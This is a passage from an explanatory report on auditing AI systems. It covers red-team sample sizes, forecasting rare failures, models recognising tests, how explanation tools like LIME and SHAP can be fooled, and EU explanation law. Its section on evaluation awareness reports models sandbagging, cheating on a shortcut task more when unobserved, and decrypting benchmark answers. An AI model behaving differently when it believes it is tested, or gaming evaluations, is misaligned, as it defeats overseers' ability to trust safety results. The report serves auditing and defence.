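| Cut them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many prompts. The right row depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should ask for the hundredfold cut. Existing practice could handle 915 prompts, but nowhere near 92,097.

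For some dangers, no practical test is big enough. Kaur uses 100,000 independent prompts as an illustrative limit. If the worrying failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on that many prompts cannot halve the odds that the system is dangerous. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, since nobody has good measurements. But if one is, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

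Comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. If one model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and another on 0.5 per cent, a team must test each on about 3,679 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23 per cent.

Kaur also uses the formula against critics who consider safety benchmarks almost worthless. In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds more than a single failure does whenever the worrying rate is above 0.133 per cent. At a worrying rate of 1 per cent, the worrying model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and the safer one two or three times. A single failure is fewer than expected from either model, so it also favours the safer hypothesis, though less strongly than no failures would. One failure counts against the model only when the worrying rate is below about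 0.27 per cent, so the clean result is the stronger of two opposing pieces of evidence only between 0.133 and 0.27 per cent. The comparison also concerns only failure rates, and a lender that has seen its chatbot disclose one balance has a flaw to repair whatever the odds.

### What counts as a trial

The table assumes independent trials, but test prompts often aren't independent. Testers tend to write them in families by rewording a template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* measures how similarly the model treats prompts in the same family. With families of 25 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three would then give an upper bound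 of nearly 2 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for published figures.

In a report on its model Claude 2, for example, Anthropic said it had found harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful, so responses to the same prompt were clearly related. Readers can work out the share of prompts that produced harmful responses, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users encounter. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harmful-output rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

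Counting trials is hardest in an adaptive campaign, where a tester reads each reply before writing the next message. An expert who sends 100 messages this way has run one trial by Kaur's count, because each message depends on the last. If the expert never thinks of the right approach, all 100 may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires a different tester, or at least a fresh start, with nothing carried over from the first.

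One such trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur illustrates this with invented percentages. If a campaign would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, then 10 per cent of unsafe models would survive it, compared with 90 per cent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign therefore reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much, if the worrying failure rate is 0.1 per cent. But if the campaign would also break 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An attack success rate alone cannot distinguish the two campaigns, because it doesn't include how often the same attack would break an acceptable model.

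Measuring how often red teams find a weakness requires a positive control, a model known to have that weakness. The lender could plant a flaw in a copy of its chatbot and see how many red teams found it. If most of them missed it, their failure to find anything in the real chatbot would be weak evidence that it is safe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Measuring how often a campaign breaks an acceptable model is even harder, because someone must first establish that the model is acceptable.

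The test must also resemble real use. A system that passes 520 questions about mortgages may still fail often on questions about overdrafts. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Attackers can also reword a request that a model has learned to refuse, for example by putting it in the past tense or another language.

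Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and follows from the 1983 result. The failure rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates, so the table shows how many prompts are needed if a danger has a given rate, but not which dangers have that rate. The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Tests of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts can provide useful evidence about failures that occur once in a hundred replies, but very little about failures that occur once in ten thousand.

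### Forecasting from near misses

These limits apply when each prompt yields only a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure. A model's replies are partly random, so a prompt that the model refuses in one test might still produce dangerous instructions once in 1,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many replies or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence.

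A developer with 1,000 test queries can then forecast the most dangerous of 100,000:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *q* of every test query, and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each of these to a score, −ln(−ln *q*). A probability of 1 per cent becomes −1.53, and 50 per cent becomes 0.37.
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts under fairly general conditions that the highest points will lie close to a straight line.
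4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each substance, then used small samples to forecast the highest probability in much larger ones and compared the forecasts with the true values. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, 72 per cent were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large.

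Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method underestimated the true risk 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the most dangerous few, did so 72 per cent of the time. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if it contained a key piece of dangerous information. Their predictions of whether the worst query would get such a reply in more than half of its tries were correct 75 per cent of the time.

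They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. This chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because small chances add up over many different queries, just as they do over repeated tries of one attack. A developer that looked only for reliable jailbreaks would miss this risk.

The method gets round part of the sample-size problem by assuming that the line stays straight beyond the data. Because it relies on only ten queries, an unlucky sample can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the sample, with test and deployment queries from the same source. They did not test it with attackers who adapt to the model or customers who find new uses for the model. The method might help the lender forecast how often familiar kinds of question will cause trouble, but not what new attacks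 fraudsters will devise.

### When a model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model might deliberately do badly on tests of these abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well because it expects someone to be checking.

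*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed the models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked whether each was a test. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided that the models answered honestly. They did not measure whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

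In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six of the company's models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, positive when the stated purpose was correct and negative when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a separate finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested.

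An experiment on one of Anthropic's latest models had a more worrying result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. They may also be compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line both identified the task as part of a benchmark and hinted at what the benchmark measured.

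Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 linked such signs to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to trust the results less, or by how much.

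Reading what a model writes is a poor substitute for examining its internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, unofficial notes on Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test, while its text did not, in 6.5 per cent of individual turns in the company's behavioural tests. In 0.8 per cent of turns, only its text suggested this.

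A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise that it is being tested, and how much weaker depends on when it does so. Suppose a model recognises half of the prompts as tests, one at a time, and behaves well on those. It then fails half as often in the test as in use, and the red team can compensate with about twice as many prompts. But suppose an unsafe model has a 50 per cent chance of recognising the whole test at the start and behaving well throughout. It would pass at least half the time, however long the test was. A safe model can't do better than pass every time, so a clean result can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe. If the chance of recognition were 20 per cent, a clean result could cut those odds by at most a factor of five. Kaur makes this argument more generally, that one strategic choice by the model can limit the evidence from every prompt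 that follows.

A positive control doesn't solve this. If the real model detects that it is being tested but the model with the planted flaw doesn't, the red team will seem better at finding the flaw than it is.

Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. If OpenAI's six models also did worse than usual in a test they still passed, the clean result would understate their safety. Recognition can also inflate ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web research test worked out which test it was and decrypted the answers. Evaluators therefore have to measure the size and direction of the effect for each model and each kind of test.

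Some testers have responded by withholding results. Anthropic said it would not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to provoke blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's output had often included statements that it was being tested, and the company did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue any assessment for a similar reason.

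Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of recognition beside every safety result. Hsu and Arnesen go further and compare tests directly with real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two. The comparison requires records of what customers ask and what the model does in response. Li and colleagues had to assemble their records from public sources, and they doubt that these match any one company's traffic.

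## Can explanations of scoring models be relied on in an audit?

An auditor can use red teams and outcome statistics to study what a system does, but may also need to know why, for instance to test a lender's claim that its credit-scoring model ignores applicants' sex. Suppose the lender hands over explanations of 1,000 refusals, and none mentions sex. The strength of this evidence depends on what the explanation method calculates, who ran it and how complicated the model is.

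Three widely used methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. Each explains one decision at a time and needs only black-box access.

### LIME: a simple formula near one applicant

The formula that LIME fits around one applicant is a weighted sum of her inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the method in general terms. For the lender it would work like this:

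1. Take the applicant's record, *x*, and make many altered copies by adding random noise to her income, debts and other inputs.
2. Submit each copy, *x′*, to the model and record its score, *f*(*x′*).
3. Give each copy a weight, π(*x′*), that shrinks with its distance from the real record.
4. Find the linear formula *g* that best matches the recorded scores, counting the closest copies most and using few inputs.

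In symbols, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*x′*) × [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over all the copies. The squared term is the mismatch between the model and the formula, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for each input that the formula uses. The weight is typically exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the real record and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

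The explanation consists of the weights in *g*. If income has a weight of 0.02 per £1,000, an extra £1,000 adds about 0.02 to the score of applicants very similar to this one.

LIME's explanation depends on the width of the neighbourhood that the user chooses. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the score of anyone who earns over £30,000 and otherwise ignores income. For an applicant on £35,000, a narrow neighbourhood contains almost nobody below the threshold, so LIME gives income a weight near zero. A wide neighbourhood includes people on both sides, so the weight is substantial. Each formula fits its own neighbourhood well.

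### SHAP: sharing out the difference from the average

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, and the members are the inputs. Let *v*(*J*) be the average score when the inputs in a set *J* have the applicant's values and the other inputs vary. For a model with *d* inputs, the SHAP value of input *j* is

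φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* with *j* added) − *v*(*J*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *J* that leaves out *j*, and |*J*| is the number of inputs in the set. The second bracket is the change in the average score when *j* becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in *J* come before *j*. A SHAP value is therefore an input's average effect over every order in which someone could learn the applicant's details.

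Suppose a model uses only income and debt, and the average scores are:

| What is known about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Her income | 0.70 |
| Her debt | 0.40 |
| Both (her actual score) | 0.65 |

There are two orderings. If income comes first, it raises the score by 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70, and debt then lowers it by 0.05. If debt comes first, it lowers the score by 0.10, and income then raises it by 0.25. The SHAP values are the averages:

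- Income: (0.20 + 0.25) / 2 = +0.225
- Debt: (−0.10 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.075

The Shapley values add up to 0.15, exactly the gap between her score and the average. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) report in *SHLIME* that SHAP's inventors proved that only Shapley values combine this property with two others. The other two are that an absent input gets a value of zero, and that an input whose contribution grows never gets a lower value.

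An auditor who trusts the calculation can conclude that this applicant scored 0.15 above the average, and that on balance her income pushed the score up and her debt pushed it down. The auditor can't conclude that paying off her debt would add 0.075 to her score, because the calculation compares her debt with other people's debts, not with a smaller debt of her own. The auditor also can't work out the underlying averages from the SHAP values, because a model with averages of 0.725 for income alone and 0.425 for debt alone would produce the same two values.

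A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores an input. If the average score were 0.50 when neither input was known, 0.60 when only one input was known and 0.50 when both were known, each input would raise the score by 0.10 when added first and lower it by 0.10 when added second. Both would get a value of zero, although the model uses both. Even a correct explanation that contains only income and debt can't rule out discrimination, because income may be standing in for sex. An auditor has to compare outcomes between groups to detect that.

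There is also more than one way to let the unknown inputs vary. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the common "interventional" version, which fills them in from the whole population, whatever the applicant's other details. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives a version that averages only over people who share the applicant's known details. Suppose a model uses income but ignores postcode, and richer people live in certain postcodes. The interventional version gives postcode a value of zero. The other version may give it a positive value, because postcode helps to predict income and therefore the score. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes needs the interventional version.

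### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "if your debts had been £4,000 lower, we would have approved the loan". Günther and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change *v* for which *x* + *v* receives a different decision from the original input *x*. "Smallest" requires a measure of distance, so somebody has to decide, for example, how many pounds of income count as equal to a year of employment.

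A counterfactual is called strong if no smaller change would reverse the decision, and weak if it reverses the decision whether or not a smaller change would. In practice, software searches until it finds a reasonably close record with a different decision, so the change it reports is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

An auditor can easily check a counterfactual by submitting the altered record and seeing whether the model approves it. But this confirms the decision for only one hypothetical applicant. The model might decide differently for someone whose debts are £4,000 lower but whose income has also fallen slightly.

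### How to hide a racist model from LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues showed that the owner of a discriminatory model can control what LIME and SHAP report about it. They imagined a company that wants to use a biased model and a regulator that will examine the model with these tools before approving it.

The attack exploits both methods' reliance on invented records. LIME adds noise to a real record, and SHAP replaces some of its values with values from elsewhere in the data. The results often look unlike any real person, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Slack and colleagues trained a second model to recognise such records and combined it with two decision rules, one biased and one harmless. The combined model applied the biased rule to records that looked real and the harmless rule to those that looked invented. The explanations therefore mostly reflected the harmless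 rule, even though the model would apply the biased one to real people.

The researchers tested this on three datasets: 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida with scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending; 1,994 US communities with their crime rates; and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule used only race in the first two datasets and only sex in the third. The harmless rule used a decoy, which was the size of repayments relative to income for the German loans and an artificial input unrelated to race for the other two datasets. Without the attack, both tools correctly ranked race or sex as the most important input. The table gives the share of test records for which the attack moved race or sex out of first place when the harmless rule used one decoy.

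| Data | Biased rule used | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| US communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | Sex | 91% | 85% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the decoy's weight went from zero to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless rule combined two decoys. The attack then succeeded for 67 per cent of COMPAS defendants and 71 per cent of communities. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the score and the average score, so when no single input explains the score, SHAP divides that difference among several inputs, including race.

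The model built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased rule on every test record. The model built to fool SHAP matched the rule's decisions for 91 per cent of COMPAS defendants, 80 per cent of German applicants and 75 per cent of communities, because it sometimes misclassified real records as invented ones.

These models were extreme. A comparison of outcomes would have exposed them at once, since a rule based only on race gives everyone of the same race the same result. The experiment is not evidence that any company has built such a model, but it does establish that explanations from LIME or SHAP can't rule out discrimination in a model whose owner has a reason to hide it. The 1,000 explanations that never mention sex are weak evidence if the lender built the model knowing which tool the auditor would use.

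Auditors can make the attack harder by keeping their choice of tool secret or by using both LIME and SHAP. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing a tool's settings helped less. The attack on LIME worked equally well over a wide range of neighbourhood widths.

Chauhan and colleagues tried to make the tools themselves harder to fool. After repeating the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, they multiplied each input's LIME value by its SHAP value, hoping to combine the strengths of both. LIME works until the attacker becomes good at recognising invented records and then fails abruptly, while SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. The combination held up better than either method alone. But the attackers in this test were built to fool LIME or SHAP, not the combination, and Chauhan and colleagues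 acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also didn't test whether the combined values explain ordinary models that aren't designed to deceive. An auditor shouldn't treat the new method as secure until someone has attacked it directly.

Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications, doubt that any such repair can succeed completely. Their concern is models that reach fair outcomes by unfair reasoning. In their example, a lender approves two applicants who differ only in their protected group, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. They argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model is free of such differences, because the question is causal and data cannot answer it without further assumptions.

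### When an honest explanation is still uninformative

The attacks need a dishonest model builder, but Günther and colleagues prove that common explanation methods can fail even when everyone is honest and the calculations are exact.

The analysis starts from what the recipient already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a score. Many trees fit this description. Learning the applicant's score rules out every tree that would have given her a different one, and the trees that remain form the set *F*(predict). The explanation of her score may rule out more, leaving the smaller set *F*(explain). The question is whether this second step reveals anything about how the model treats other people.

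To answer it, take a random sample *S* of other applicants and list every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if it can shorten this list, or more exactly if, for some size of sample,

Pr( *F*(explain) on *S* ⊊ *F*(predict) on *S* ) > 0

where ⊊ means that every combination in the first list is also in the second, but not the reverse. If the probability is zero, the recipient can draw no certain conclusion about the sample that she couldn't have drawn from her own score.

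Faithfulness is not enough to pass this test. An "explanation" that merely repeats the applicant's score is perfectly faithful, but rules out nothing.

The simplest case is a model whose score is a straight-line function of the inputs. If the person receiving the explanation knows the model has this form, she can work out the whole line, and so everybody's score, from her own score and the slope at her position. But if the line can have tiny wiggles, too small to affect any decision, the slope at one point could be almost anything, whatever the overall trend, and she can learn nothing from it about other applicants. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as a variant of such slope-based explanations, and many of their negative results extend to methods that use only the slope.

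SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even though it draws on scores from all over the data. In the interventional version, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of records that share at least one exact value with hers. A tree with unlimited questions can put each person in a sample into a box so small that it contains no such record. Those people can then be given any scores at all without changing her explanation. If the tree has at most *K* questions in a row, it has at most 2*ᴷ* boxes, and a large enough sample uses them all up, so the scores can no longer be set freely. SHAP therefore becomes informative if the recipient knows this limit and the sample is large enough.

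The other results follow the same pattern:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at one point | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and can't change too fast |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the score can't change too fast and the counterfactual's own score is given |
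| Strong counterfactual | (None of the above) | The counterfactual is the closest one |

A strong counterfactual is informative because everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is must get the same decision as she did, whereas a weak one guarantees nothing about anyone else's decision.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. The lender's 1,000 explanations would be no more informative in this sense than one. This matters because people often average SHAP values over many customers to describe a model as a whole.

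The theorems assume inputs that vary continuously, such as income, whereas many applicants share categories such as "permanent job". They also consider only whether explanations rule out models with certainty. A thousand similar explanations might make some models very unlikely without strictly ruling them out, and Günther and colleagues leave that possibility to future work. The framework also does not yet measure how much an explanation reveals. For example, limiting a tree to 30 questions makes SHAP informative in principle, but a tree that deep can have over a billion boxes, so the information may be negligible.

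Günther and colleagues think these methods have some use. A programmer who follows a misleading clue while looking for a bug may lose only an hour, but an auditor or a court needs reliable conclusions.

Their positive results suggest remedying this by supplying a guarantee about the model with the explanation. Suppose the lender proves that a £1,000 change in debt can never move the score by more than 0.02. The applicant's counterfactual, with debts £4,000 lower, scores 0.06 above the cut-off. Anyone whose debts are within £3,000 of the counterfactual's, and who matches it in every other respect, would therefore also be approved. Without the guarantee, the applicant knows the result for only one level of debt. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) develops this idea into "explanation cards" that accompany an explanation, with worked examples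 for loan counterfactuals and for SHAP in medical diagnosis. But proving the guarantee takes more access to the model than an outside auditor usually has.

### Disagreement and cherry-picking

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision, which need not mean that one of them is wrong. In the example with the £30,000 threshold, a narrow LIME fit gives income a weight near zero for the applicant on £35,000, because a small change in her income would make no difference. SHAP gives income a positive value, because she is above a threshold that many people don't reach.

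Auditors have no agreed way to choose between such answers. O'Shaughnessy (2023) reports in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* that data scientists lack reliable rules for resolving disagreements and tend to prefer methods that match their intuitions. Metrics of explanation quality don't resolve the disagreements either, because they measure different things and give conflicting results.

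A company can exploit this freedom without tampering with its model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example. Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but Bob leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

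Hinns and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. Bob's explanation was cherry-picked in this sense, because he had said that he preferred explanations that change the fewest details, but he gave one that changed two when another changed only one.

A cleverer provider would choose the criterion after seeing the results. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Of five counterfactuals, the one with the fewest changes is to be a man and earn €3,000 more. The one with the smallest overall distance, by a standard measure, is to have a permanent job, be a year older and earn €1,000 more. The provider can report the second, name distance as the criterion and pass an inspection.

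The researchers also tested how easily an auditor could catch this, using a standard set of census records and a popular counterfactual program called DiCE. The provider claimed to choose the explanations with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the code and could reproduce the provider's candidate explanations. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten records, but for eight of the first 100 people, the provider's explanation was worse than the best available, which was enough to expose the deception.

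Detection is much harder if the auditor doesn't know the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with different seeds, with and without the ban on sensitive details. The ban should have led to more changes per explanation, because it removed some options. But in 25 of 100 paired comparisons it led to fewer on average, because DiCE stops at the first solution it finds. A dishonest provider could therefore look better than an honest one. The researchers consider detection practically impossible if the auditor has only the explanations.

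They conclude that regulators should rely less on catching cherry-picking afterwards and more on standard procedures and reproducible results. Fixing the criterion, the program and the seed before anyone sees an explanation would help most. More simply, an auditor with black-box access can ignore the lender's explanations and produce new ones. Changing only the sex on each of several thousand real applications would have exposed Bob's model quickly, but this test would not expose a model that uses some other detail as a stand-in for sex.

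### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models that are readable by design. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) restates two of the reasons. Post-hoc explanations are unstable, since two nearly identical applicants can get the same decision with very different explanations. They are also hard to contest, because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. The second objection seems right about LIME. An exact SHAP value is a fact about the model, but it compresses so much that an applicant still can't find the step she objects to.

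When a scoring model is a table of points, the table is also the explanation. Suppose the lender's table gives 40 points for a credit history of over five years and 15 for a shorter one, and the applicant is 20 points short of the cut-off. She can see that a longer history would have given her 25 more points, enough to pass. She can check the arithmetic, or argue that the rule is unfair to young people. An auditor can see from the table how the model treats every possible applicant, which no number of individual explanations would guarantee.

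SHAP also works best on such models. If a score is a sum of separate points for each input, an input's SHAP value is the applicant's points for it minus the average points. Her explanation still gives only her own place in each row of the table, so the auditor needs the table itself. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP stays uninformative for these additive models if each row can be arbitrarily complicated.

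How much accuracy a lender loses by choosing a readable model over a complex one with post-hoc explanations depends on the task, so the lender should measure the loss instead of assuming a trade-off. The usual objection to readable models, that they predict less well, has less force in credit than elsewhere because retail banks have long used simple scorecards, as Hinns and colleagues point out. Leonelli argues that this choice has largely disappeared for language models, because a decision tree can't replace them, and the tools for explaining language models are different.

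Slack and colleagues cite earlier work showing that bias can be hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because harmless-looking inputs are correlated with race or sex. An auditor can see from a points table that the model rewards long credit histories, but needs data on the applicants to find out whether this disadvantages women.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires the decision or the person consents to it. In these two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

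Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71 of the preamble, and as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, a recital is not binding. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars also doubted whether such a right would be effective, partly because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A credit agency could argue that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The EU Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether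 to offer someone a contract.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the remaining argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of the assessment's result, so the explanation failed a basic test of faithfulness.

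An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who was scored should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the woman could check all this.

The Court of Justice ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data the company used and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell someone how far a change in her data would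 have led to a different result.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. But a company can't refuse disclosure just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling rejected an Austrian law that generally excluded access to trade secrets.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to significant decisions based on the output of systems the Act lists as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR's rule, its wording does not require the decision to be solely automated. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers similar rights. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to interpreting them, but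 acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

Of the three methods, counterfactuals come closest to what the Court described. They are short and understandable, and they state how a change in the data would have altered the result. But Bob's answer to Alice would also fit that description, and it would be hard to defend as an account of the principles "actually applied" because it omits the one Alice would most want to contest. She would have no way of knowing that it had been left out. A lender that relies on counterfactuals should therefore be ready to show a regulator how it chose them.

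SHAP values can indicate which data mattered, but an applicant may mistake them for advice on what to change. LIME is the poorest fit, because its formula only approximates the procedure that the lender applied. US law requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors they scored. O'Shaughnessy reports that in 2022 the US consumer-credit regulator warned that explanations based on approximate models might not meet this standard, and that a model's complexity was no excuse.

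The points table meets the European standard most easily. The lender can tell the applicant that she was 20 points short and that a longer credit history would have given her 25 more. Even if the full table is a trade secret, a regulator can check that explanation against it. With a complex model, the regulator would first have to establish that the explanation accurately reflected how the model produced the score.

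## Can tools that explain language models reveal hidden behaviour?

The lender's chatbot has no points table to publish, and LIME and SHAP are poorly suited to paragraphs of text because they divide one score among a short list of inputs. An auditor may still need to know why the chatbot answers as it does, and whether its language model has unnoticed habits, such as steering customers towards its developer's other products. The auditor can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or use software that turns the model's internal activity into something readable.

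### The model's stated reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Anyone with access to this text can read it without special software. It is a faithful explanation only if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question many times, then repeat it with an added line saying that a professor favours answer B. If the model picks B far more often with the line, the hint influenced its answers, and faithful reasoning should give it as a reason. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies a strict version of this test. Three judge models read the reasoning and count it as faithful only if it shows that the model relied on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the hint and then works out the answer independently doesn't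 count. A judge that accepted every mention would rate the same model as more faithful.

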